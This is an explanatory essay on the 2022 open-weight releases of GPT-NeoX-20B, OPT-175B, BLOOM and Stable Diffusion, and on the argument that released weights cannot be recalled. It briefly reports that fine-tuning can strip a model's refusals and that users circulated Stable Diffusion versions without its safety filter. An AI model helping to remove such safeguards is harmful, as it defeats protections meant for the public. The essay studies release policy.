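# The open-weight releases of OPT-175B, BLOOM and Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the argument that released weights cannot be recalled

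## What model weights are and how models were shared in early 2022

In 2022 four organisations gave outsiders copies of large AI models. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, published the language model GPT-NeoX-20B in February. Meta offered the language model OPT-175B in May to researchers who applied for it. BigScience, an international project of more than 1,000 researchers, published the multilingual language model BLOOM in July, and the start-up Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August. Google described LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen in papers but did not release the models.

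The main objection to releasing models this way is that the developer cannot recall the files once people have copied them, so a harmful ability discovered a year later stays available to everyone with a copy. How far this objection applies to a release depends on what people received, what equipment they needed to use it, and how much control the developer kept.

### Weights, parameters and training

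The files consist mostly of numbers called weights. A model of this kind is a neural network, a program in which many simple units, arranged in layers, pass numbers to one another. Each weight is the strength of a connection between two units. In training, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains, the network receives examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a passage. BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

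No one writes a model's weights by hand, and people can't tell what the model can do by reading them, so they run it to find out. Anyone who has the weights, a program to run the network and suitable hardware can run the model and change its weights.

A parameter is any number that training adjusts. Nearly all parameters are weights, and most writers use the two words interchangeably. BLOOM has 176,247,271,424 parameters, according to its model card, or descriptive page (BigScience, 2022). The parameter count measures a model's size and roughly indicates what it costs to train and run. When one developer trains several models in the same way, the larger ones tend to perform better, but the count is a poor guide to ability across developers. BigScience's card compares BLOOM with OPT-175B, which is almost the same size, on a set of Python programming problems. With a single attempt per problem,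 BLOOM's success rate was 15.5% and OPT-175B's was zero. Some models are also "sparse", meaning they use only part of their weights for any one input, so a sparse model with a trillion parameters may do less computation per word than a "dense" one with 200 billion.

Training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, which engineers call inference. The developers' paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports that training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The developers later ran the finished model on 16 GPUs for their own service. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports that running it takes 16 GPUs of an older type. A person who downloads weights therefore avoids the expense of training and pays only to run the model.

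### File size and who can use a download

The cheaper step can still be out of reach. Meta kept OPT-175B's weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, so the storage they need is

175,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 350,000,000,000 bytes, or 350 gigabytes (GB).

BLOOM, slightly larger, comes to 352 GB by the same sum. A BigScience member gave that figure to a user, mishavee, in *How large is Bloom exactly to load all the checkpoints*, a discussion on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. (BigScience's model card lists 329 GB, which is the same quantity in units of 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes.)

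Many people could store a file of this size in 2022, but running the model was harder. To work at a useful speed, its weights had to fit in GPU memory. The chips that Meta and BigScience used for training had 80 GB each, so the weights alone would fill more than four of them. The best graphics cards for home computers had 24 GB. Universities, companies and people who rented cloud computers could run OPT-175B or BLOOM, but most hobbyists could not.

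Users could get around the limit with software that leaves most of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk and fetches them as needed. The BigScience member thought a single 80 GB chip would then be enough even for further training, though it would be "very slow". Users could also round each weight to one byte, which halves the file size but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Stable Diffusion needed no such measures. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in September 2022 that the weights took up 4.2 GB and that optimised versions ran on home graphics cards several years old. At four bytes per weight, the usual format for that file, this is about a billion parameters. The file was roughly one eightieth the size of OPT-175B's. Neither Stability AI nor Meta could recall copies of its model, but far more people could use Stable Diffusion.

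### Prompting and fine-tuning

Users can change a model's output in two main ways. The first is prompting, which means choosing the model's input text, such as a question, an instruction or a few worked examples. Prompting doesn't change the weights, but a good prompt can bring out abilities that the developer never trained for directly. OpenAI reported in 2019 that its language model GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some degree if the prompt set up the task well.

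Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, which changes the model's weights. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, working with OpenAI, fine-tuned the same model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and used it to generate synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It is much less demanding than training a model from scratch, but it needs more memory than running the model because the training program stores additional numbers for every weight. BLOOM's files grow from 329 GB to 2.3 terabytes when they include these numbers.

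Researchers use the word elicitation for getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompting it, fine-tuning it or connecting it to other tools. Anyone with access to the model can prompt it, but fine-tuning requires either the weights or a developer who offers it as a service.

### Forms of access

Developers have several options between secrecy and free download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release and observes that more open levels make outside research and auditing easier but risks harder to control. The levels also differ in what the developer can still change after release.

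At the closed end, a developer publishes only a paper. The developer can retrain the model, add safeguards or delete it without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders have to rely on the results and samples the developer selects, and Solaiman notes that a company can choose harmless ones, such as pictures with animals but no people. The paper does reveal the method, which a well-funded rival may be able to use to build a similar model.

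With access through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders send requests to it over the internet. The developer can filter requests and answers, limit their number, ban a user, replace the model for everybody at once or shut it down. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how this worked with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI reviewed proposed uses, set quotas, and stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse the model. Some kinds of misuse, such as spam for dubious medical products, were unexpected or more common than expected. OpenAI also capped the length of outputs because it feared long propaganda articles, then found in a pilot study that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for the misuse it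 missed. It does show a developer revising its safeguards after release, which is the main thing that API access makes possible. However, researchers cannot examine the weights, and they may lose the model they are studying when the company retires it.

In a gated release, the developer gives the weights to applicants it approves. Meta released OPT-175B this way. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) explains that the company screened each request by hand and then sent a download link. After sending the link, Meta could still hold recipients to the licence they had accepted and stop approving new applicants, but it could not see what recipients did with the file, update their copies or switch them off. Solaiman considers such gates unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share things with colleagues, but still useful for slowing the spread of the weights. If the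 developer instead offers the model through a gated API, it can withdraw permission at any time.

An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights file. Some developers attach a use-restricted licence, which permits free download and reuse but forbids listed uses. The main examples from 2022 are the RAIL licences of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. Such a licence gives the developer grounds for a legal complaint against a user it can identify, but it does not stop the model from running. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judge these limits hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. Users can also remove filters that run on their own machines. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked offensive images, and according to CSET people quickly built and circulated versions without it. The developer can publish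 an improved model, but users choose whether to adopt it. It can also ask the hosting site to take the file down, which makes new copies harder to find but does not remove existing ones.

Other developers publish weights under an ordinary open-source software licence with no list of forbidden uses, so they also give up the legal complaint against people who misuse the model. They have the same technical control over the weights as a developer with a use-restricted licence.

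Many writers in 2022 called all these downloads "open source". In software, that term implies freedom to use the product for any purpose, and many people think that for AI models it should also require the training code and data. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download and modify, whatever else the developer holds back. The narrower term suits the question of recall because the weights are what a user needs to run the model.

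### From GPT-2 to the start of 2022

Until 2019 AI researchers normally shared the models they trained. OpenAI departed from this custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would publish only a much smaller version for the moment. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the work. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively and that some suspected a bid for publicity.

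OpenAI then carried out a staged release, in which a developer publishes versions of increasing size and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. It released a model of 124 million parameters in February, one of 355 million in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. (Its first announcements gave slightly lower counts for the smaller models.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff watched online forums for signs of misuse between releases and tested ways of detecting machine-written text. Four universities and research institutes studied the larger versions early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

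The evidence from these months favoured release. People in a survey by Cornell University rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91, so releasing the full model after the 774-million one seemed to add little risk. OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of it, though it conceded that it knew little about what governments or sophisticated criminals might be doing. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group of students had published a similar model.

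Staged release gives a developer more time and the chance to stop before the next stage, but it does not make any stage reversible. If serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter model had come to light in October 2019, OpenAI could have withheld the full version but could not have retrieved the model it had already released.

OpenAI offered access to GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, through an API in June 2020, partly so that it could respond to misuse. Access was at first limited to a small group, with a waiting list that the company had dropped by March 2022. Other large developers shared less. DeepMind, Google's sister company, for example, described its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher in a paper but gave outsiders no access. Solaiman surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that language models below about six billion parameters were mostly released fairly openly,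 while stronger ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed.

In *OPT*, the paper on Meta's model, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that only a few rich laboratories had full access to large language models, and listed the exceptions. Meta had already released dense models of up to 13 billion parameters and sparse ones of up to 1.1 trillion, EleutherAI had reached 20 billion with GPT-NeoX-20B, and the software company Salesforce had released models too. But no one outside the large laboratories could yet download a dense model as large as GPT-3.

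The table lists the models of 2022 in order of publication, with the access that each developer first gave.

| Month (2022) | Model | Developer | Size in parameters | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | LaMDA (dialogue) | Google | 137 billion | Paper only |
| February | GPT-NeoX-20B (text) | EleutherAI | 20 billion | Open-weight, no use restrictions |
| April | PaLM (text) | Google | 540 billion | Paper only |
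| May | OPT-175B (text) | Meta | 175 billion | Gated, for non-commercial research; smaller versions open to download |
| May | Imagen (images) | Google | 2 billion in its main image network | Paper only |
| July | BLOOM (text) | BigScience | 176 billion | Open-weight, use-restricted licence |
| August | Stable Diffusion (images) | Stability AI | About 1 billion | Open-weight, use-restricted licence |

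## The argument that released weights cannot be taken back

OpenAI gave an early version of the argument in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an API and did not release the weights. Its announcement gave three reasons (OpenAI, 2020). First, selling access would help pay for research. Second, the models were so large and costly to run that few organisations besides big companies could have used the weights. Third, OpenAI wanted to limit misuse. It found it hard to predict what people would do with its models, so it preferred to start with a small group and widen access over time, rather than make an open-source release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

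OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion and listed income first among its reasons. The reasoning may still be sound. A developer can't foresee every use of a model, and it can restrict an API later but not a downloaded file.

Bengio and colleagues, whose 2026 report had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, state the point as a general rule: "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." While OpenAI wrote about harmful applications of a general text generator, Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice develop a biological weapon, which a model may have without its developer's knowledge.

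Some developers of open models accept that released weights cannot be recalled. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has released open models. They infer that developers should act on weaker signs of danger when testing an open-weight model than when testing a closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that irreversibility makes every precaution before release more important.

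### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies.
2. Testing before release misses some of the model's abilities.
3. Some of the abilities that testing misses may be harmful.
4. The developer could instead offer the model in a way that it can reverse, such as through an API.

If all four premises are true, a developer needs stronger grounds for publishing weights than for opening an API. Each premise contributes to this conclusion. If testing found every harm, for example, the developer could weigh known harms against known benefits before release, and would have no reason to keep the option of reversing its decision. If no reversible form of access existed, the developer would have to choose between publishing the weights and giving outsiders no access, and being cautious would mean giving up much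 more.

Few people dispute that released weights cannot be recalled, though Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from a hosting site creates a significant barrier for many casual misusers.

How likely a missed ability is to be harmful depends largely on how capable the model is. In 2022 the best language models scored about 40% below biologists with doctorates on open-ended biology questions, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute. Open-weight models have stayed close to the leading models. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, and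 the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. In biology, the premise was therefore weaker for the models of 2022 than it is for current ones. Spam and propaganda need far less skill, as the experiments with GPT-2 had already shown.

### Abilities that a prompt brought out

The premise about missed abilities needs the most evidence, and a striking piece of it appeared in May 2022, the month Meta released OPT-175B. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu et al., 2022) tested whether one added sentence could change how well a language model solves problems. Two of its test sets, MultiArith and GSM8K, contain multi-step arithmetic word problems.

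In the ordinary condition, the researchers gave the model a question and asked for the answer. In the other, they began the answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and its generated reasoning, and asked for the final answer. Both conditions used the same weights, and neither prompt contained worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

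| Model | Test | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | MultiArith | 25.5 | 66.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion | MultiArith | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| OPT, 13 billion | MultiArith | 3.7 | 2.2 |
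| T0, 11 billion | MultiArith | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | MultiArith | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | MultiArith | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | MultiArith | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The largest gains came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Giving this model eight solved problems in the prompt, without the reasoning, had raised its MultiArith score only to 33.8%.

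The sentence was almost useless with the smaller models in the last five rows, whose weights anyone could download, and four of the five did slightly worse with it. Kojima and colleagues did not test OPT-175B. The nearest comparison is the original GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters and improved from 3.3% to 19.0%. Someone who tried the sentence only on the smaller OPT models might therefore have wrongly concluded that it would not help the large one.

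The wording of the prompt also affected the score. With text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as adding no sentence. Step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the score on a test of common sense.

Kojima and colleagues also generated 40 answers from PaLM for each GSM8K question and took the most common one, which raised the model's score from 43.0% to 70.1%. PaLM's score had thus risen from 12.5% to 70.1% without any change to its weights. In November 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described an automatic search for better prompts. The sentence it found raised text-davinci-002's score to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K.

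These experiments involved school arithmetic, which is harmless, so they support only the claim that testers can overlook an ability. They support that claim well, because outsiders had been using GPT-3 through the API for almost two years and two researchers had proposed a similar sentence in 2021, yet no one had measured its effect across a range of tasks.

### Gains from further training and tools

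People who hold the weights can also fine-tune a model in any way they like and connect it to any tool. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. To compare them, they estimated how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with computing power *C* reaches, with the help of a technique, a score that would otherwise have required *C′*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

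*C′ / C*.

In one example, researchers fine-tuned a copy of a language model to judge solutions to GSM8K problems. For each problem, they generated 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest rating. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power, so the method improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing power would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.05% of the computing power of the original training, but producing each answer then took about 200 times as much computing power as before.

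Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, some had a gain above 20, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose writers may have chosen tests that made their methods look good. The estimate for step-by-step prompting, for instance, is probably too high because it depends on a comparison with the largest PaLM model, which Google had trained too little for its size. A high figure can also reflect a small improvement, since extra training hardly helps on some tests.

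Even so, Davidson and colleagues conclude that a developer should treat the dangerous abilities it measures as a lower bound. They recommend a safety buffer, which means taking protective measures before the model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. The AI company Anthropic, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer with an API may need less of a buffer, because it can watch what users build and intervene.

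Newer measurements also find large gains, though not on every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, studies models that developers have trained further to work through a problem before answering. On three mathematics and science tests, the extra training and longer working together improved results about as much as ten times the original computing power would have, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. On about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, the models showed essentially no gain.

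AISI studied scaffolds, programs built around a model so that it can use tools or divide up a task. On a set of software engineering problems in late 2024, the best scaffolds increased the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic one, though the gap has since narrowed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a stronger result from the evaluation organisation METR, which found that on certain tasks of this kind, the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

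The case closest to an open-weight release is in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). Researchers took Qwen-32B-Instruct, whose weights Alibaba had already published, and fine-tuned it on about 16,000 solutions generated by R1, a newer model from DeepSeek. Its average score rose from 54.2 to 69.4. Alibaba could not have run this test before release because R1 did not yet exist. *LIMO* (2025) reports that even fewer examples can draw out complex mathematical reasoning, and hypothesizes that the model had already learned what it needed in its initial training.

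Fine-tuning may also add an ability that the model did not have. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes existing behaviour more likely from training that extends what the model can do. A developer might find a latent ability by testing harder, but to anticipate an added one it has to guess what data and methods people will later have. An added ability depends less on the particular weights, however, because someone with the right data could probably add it to another model.

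Some abilities seem more likely than others to surprise developers after a model's release. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For each amount of computing power used in initial training, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of further-trained models exceed. This ceiling hardly moved over time on four of six tests, but it kept rising on hard competition mathematics. Models fresh from initial training were already close to the ceiling on a test of knowledge but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A developer's early tests are therefore probably a better guide to a model's knowledge than to the problems people will later get it to solve. However, some of the rise in mathematics may come from better initial training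 of newer models rather than improvements to old ones.

### What follows from the premises

The same test results may justify offering a model through an API but not publishing its weights, because a mistake about those results does more harm if the developer cannot correct it.

The argument does not show that developers should never publish weights, because it leaves open how likely a harmful ability is, how much damage it would do and how much people lose if they have only an API. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. People also need the weights to run a model offline or keep sensitive data on their own premises. Bengio and colleagues accept that, for models not capable enough to be dangerous, such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

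The relevant risk is only the marginal risk, the part that would not exist without the release. A developer can therefore defend a release by pointing out that similar models are already available. Bengio and colleagues caution that many releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a great deal.

Most of the discoveries described above were welcome. Step-by-step prompting, for example, made large models more useful. Publishing the weights brings in more people, who may find good uses as well as flaws. A developer that allows for unknown harms should make some allowance for unknown benefits too, although it can still get many of those benefits by publishing the weights later.

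Closing an API ends new use but doesn't undo what people have already done with the outputs, which may include training other models. Davidson and colleagues describe how researchers fine-tuned Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They report that Orca roughly matched ChatGPT in a broad range of domains. A developer that offers only API access also stays in control only while its weights are secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but thought that current security might not stop the most sophisticated attackers.

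### Option value

Economists analysed this kind of choice long before anyone released a language model. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when people do not yet know how valuable it would be if preserved. If they preserve the land, they can still develop it later, but once they develop it, they cannot restore it. Preservation therefore has an additional value if they may learn more in the meantime, because it lets them act on what they learn. A planner who compares only today's expected costs and benefits omits this value and will be too ready to build.

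Arrow and Fisher called the additional value quasi-option value, which many writers shorten to option value. Even a planner who isn't averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome should take it into account.

Published weights resemble developed land, and a model behind an API resembles preserved land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if what is unknown cannot be learned, and that the size of the gain is an empirical question. A developer that keeps its model behind an API for a year but learns nothing about it has lost a year of open access for no benefit.

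### An illustrative example

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real model.

A developer planning for two periods can either publish the weights immediately or offer an API in the first period. If it starts with the API, it closes all access at the end of that period if a harmful ability has been discovered, and otherwise publishes the weights. For simplicity, the API itself is assumed to do no harm.

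| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Benefit of open weights in each period | 10 |
| *a* | Benefit of API access in each period | 6 |
| *p* | Probability that the model has a harmful ability | 0.05 |
| *h* | Harm in the second period if it has the ability and the weights are out | 200 |
| *q* | Probability that waiting reveals the ability, if it exists | 1 |
| *r* | Share of the harm that would happen even if the developer did not publish | 0 |

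Publishing at once brings the benefit *b* twice, less the expected harm:

2*b* − *ph*.

Waiting brings *a* in the first period. What happens in the second depends on what the developer has learned:

- With probability *pq* the ability exists and the developer finds it. The developer closes access and gets no benefit, and the harm *rh* happens anyway.
- With probability *p*(1 − *q*) the ability exists but the developer does not find it. The developer publishes the weights, which brings the benefit *b* and the harm *h*.
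- With probability 1 − *p* there is no such ability. The developer publishes the weights and gets *b*.

Adding these up gives the expected value of waiting:

*a* + (1 − *pq*)*b* − *p*(1 − *q*)*h* − *pqrh*.

Subtracting the value of publishing at once leaves

*pq*((1 − *r*)*h* − *b*) − (*b* − *a*),

so waiting is better when

***pq*((1 − *r*)*h* − *b*) > *b* − *a*.**

The right side is the benefit that people miss by waiting through the first period with only an API. The left side is the value of what the developer may learn, which is the probability of finding a harmful ability in time, multiplied by the difference between the harm this prevents and the benefit of open weights that people then go without.

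With the values in the table, the left side is 0.05 × (200 − 10) = 9.5 and the right side is 10 − 6 = 4, so the developer should wait. Waiting is worth 15.5 in total, compared with 10 for publishing at once. Waiting would still be better if the probability of a harmful ability were only 2.2%.

Changing either of the last two quantities can reverse the result:

| Case | Left side | Right side | Better course |
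|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting always reveals the ability; no harm would happen anyway (*q* = 1, *r* = 0) | 9.5 | 4 | Wait |
| Waiting reveals the ability 40% of the time (*q* = 0.4, *r* = 0) | 3.8 | 4 | Publish at once |
| 60% of the harm would happen anyway (*q* = 1, *r* = 0.6) | 3.5 | 4 | Publish at once |

With the other values unchanged, the balance tips towards publishing once *q* falls below about 0.42 or *r* rises above 0.55.

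Only one of the two reversals makes publishing at once the best option. When *q* is 0.4, publishing at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.8, but the developer can also keep the API for the second period and close it only if the ability comes to light, which is worth 6 + 0.98 × 6, or about 11.9. Poor detection thus weakens the case for a short delay followed by release, but it does not make release any safer. When *r* is 0.6, keeping the API is worth only 5.7, because most of the harm happens whatever the developer does, and publishing at once is the best of the three options.

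A developer can roughly estimate *a* and *b* from what its users do with the model. It also needs to know how often longer testing uncovers abilities that earlier tests missed, to estimate *q*, and how soon others would release a similar model, to estimate *r*.

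## EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord. Its founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, wanted to replicate GPT-3 and let anyone use the result. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They were volunteers and held almost all their discussions in public.

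The group first assembled the Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text, and trained models of increasing size on it. It released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021 and GPT-J, with 6 billion, in June. A model as large as GPT-3 required far more computing power, which the cloud company CoreWeave agreed in January 2021 to provide for free. In return, according to EleutherAI's history of its first year (2021), the volunteers would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", try to make a version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. They had planned to publish anyway. EleutherAI therefore committed itself to an open-weight release about a year before it had a finished model to test.

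A worldwide chip shortage delayed the project. EleutherAI eventually used 96 GPUs to train a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. EleutherAI (2022) announced the model at the start of February and released the weights on 9 February under Apache 2.0, a software licence that lets people use, change and sell the material without listing any forbidden uses. In between, people could try the model through a hosted service run by CoreWeave and a partner. EleutherAI held back the download for that week to thank the donors of computing power, not to look for problems. It called the model a research artifact and advised against putting it into products "without careful consideration".

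GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest dense language model with public weights when it was released, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). The next largest had 13 billion parameters. It was weaker than the best version of GPT-3, averaging 49.3% against 54.0% on seven language tests in the announcement, although a bug had lowered some of its early scores. It was much easier to run than the models that followed later in the year, because it needed only two of the best consumer graphics cards.

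### The case for release

While still preparing the model, EleutherAI published its reasons for releasing it in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Black and colleagues expanded on them in an appendix to their paper.

EleutherAI's first reason for releasing the model was to support safety research. It thought the first AI able to transform society might be a scaled-up model of the same kind as GPT-3. If so, researchers could learn about dangerous future systems by studying harmless current ones, provided these were large enough. For instance, worked examples in the prompt improve the performance of large models but hardly help small ones. Researchers also needed the weights for interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. The laboratories that had large models employed many more people to improve them than to study their safety.

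This is a good reason to give researchers the weights, but it does not show that everyone should have them. A gated release would have served the researchers EleutherAI approved. But the blog post focused particularly on researchers with few resources, and an approval process can easily exclude people without the backing of a university or company.

EleutherAI's second reason was that GPT-3 already existed and had not led to disaster, so the group was "quite confident" that models of this scale were "not world-endingly dangerous". It argued that people could therefore study such models now, before more dangerous ones arrived.

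EleutherAI also argued in the post that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a simple design would work if made much larger, and any well-funded organisation could then build its own. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that it was at best about six months ahead of replications, and named several large models that other companies had already trained. It also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and reasoned that since these actors could obtain the technology regardless, withholding a model would mainly hinder everybody else.

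If EleutherAI was right, then *r* in the earlier calculation, the share of harm that would happen without the release, is close to 1, and a delay gains almost nothing. But EleutherAI offered no data for either of its 99% figures. The argument is also much stronger for governments and companies than for individuals who can fine-tune a model but could never train one, such as the person who made GPT-4chan from GPT-J in 2022. EleutherAI answered that troll farms and social-media algorithms were already doing more to spread disinformation than language models would. It compared a language model to "Photoshop for text", and thought society would have to learn to cope with machine-written text as it had with altered photographs.

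Black and colleagues also addressed the worry that the release would speed up AI development. They argued that the laboratories working hardest on more capable AI would gain least from GPT-NeoX-20B, because they already had better models, and that people with little money or equipment would gain most.

### What EleutherAI would not release

EleutherAI stated in its 2021 post that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". The GPT-NeoX-20B paper stated that the argument for publishing the model "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and asked other developers to think carefully about what they released, how and when.

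EleutherAI thus accepted that a developer may not know what its model can do, and that this can be reason enough to keep the weights private. It disagreed with OpenAI about which models' capabilities were uncertain enough to justify withholding them. Its position amounts to an informal rule that a developer may publish a model if people have used larger ones for some time without serious harm.

A developer can apply the rule without predicting every use, but it gives little guidance about models between the size of GPT-3 and a quadrillion parameters. The upper figure is more than 5,000 times the lower one, and EleutherAI did not say where in that range it would stop.

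### What GPT-3's record could show

By February 2022 people had been using GPT-3 for about 20 months. This was evidence that ordinary prompting of a model that size could not easily cause a catastrophe, since someone would probably have come close to causing one. But they had used it under the controls of OpenAI's API, and nobody outside the company had been able to run GPT-3 unmonitored or alter its weights freely. The absence of a catastrophe was also little evidence about lesser harms such as spam, which OpenAI had encountered.

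More importantly, the experience covered only the techniques that people had tried. Kojima and colleagues published their test of "Let's think step by step" three months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out. An experiment on GPT-J produced an even larger change within a year of that model's release. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, chose GPT-J because its weights and the code for fine-tuning it were public. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions such as "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" Their method had three steps:

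1. They gave the model ten solved questions with written reasoning, then had it generate reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 practice questions.
2. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Where the model had failed, they supplied the correct answer as a hint and had it generate reasoning again.
3. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning they had kept, and repeated the process with the improved model until the score stopped rising.

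The table gives scores on separate questions. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

| Model | Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Worked examples in the prompt, answers only | 20.9 |
| GPT-J | Worked examples with reasoning | 36.6 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 |
| GPT-J | STaR | 72.5 |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger | Fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 |

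Someone who tested GPT-J only with ordinary prompts in June 2021 would have found no sign of this ability. Fine-tuning it on the answers could have produced a score of 60.0%, but the last 12.5 percentage points came from a method that Zelikman and colleagues published nine months later.

The same experiments partly support EleutherAI's argument, because they suggest that a model's size still limits what later methods can achieve. STaR raised GPT-J's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, only from 3.0% to 10.7%, and it did not work with GPT-2, even on addition. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J with STaR only matched the fine-tuned GPT-3. A model much smaller than GPT-3 therefore probably had fewer undiscovered dangerous abilities. But GPT-3's uneventful record could not show how much new methods would improve GPT-3 itself, so it was a poor guide to the most that smaller models could do.

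In July 2021 OpenAI released image generators trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. According to EleutherAI's history of its second year, OpenAI was willing to release them only because they could not generate anything outside ImageNet's categories. Six days later an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and could generate pictures from written descriptions. Even thorough tests of the generators alone might have missed this ability, because it depended on a second model.

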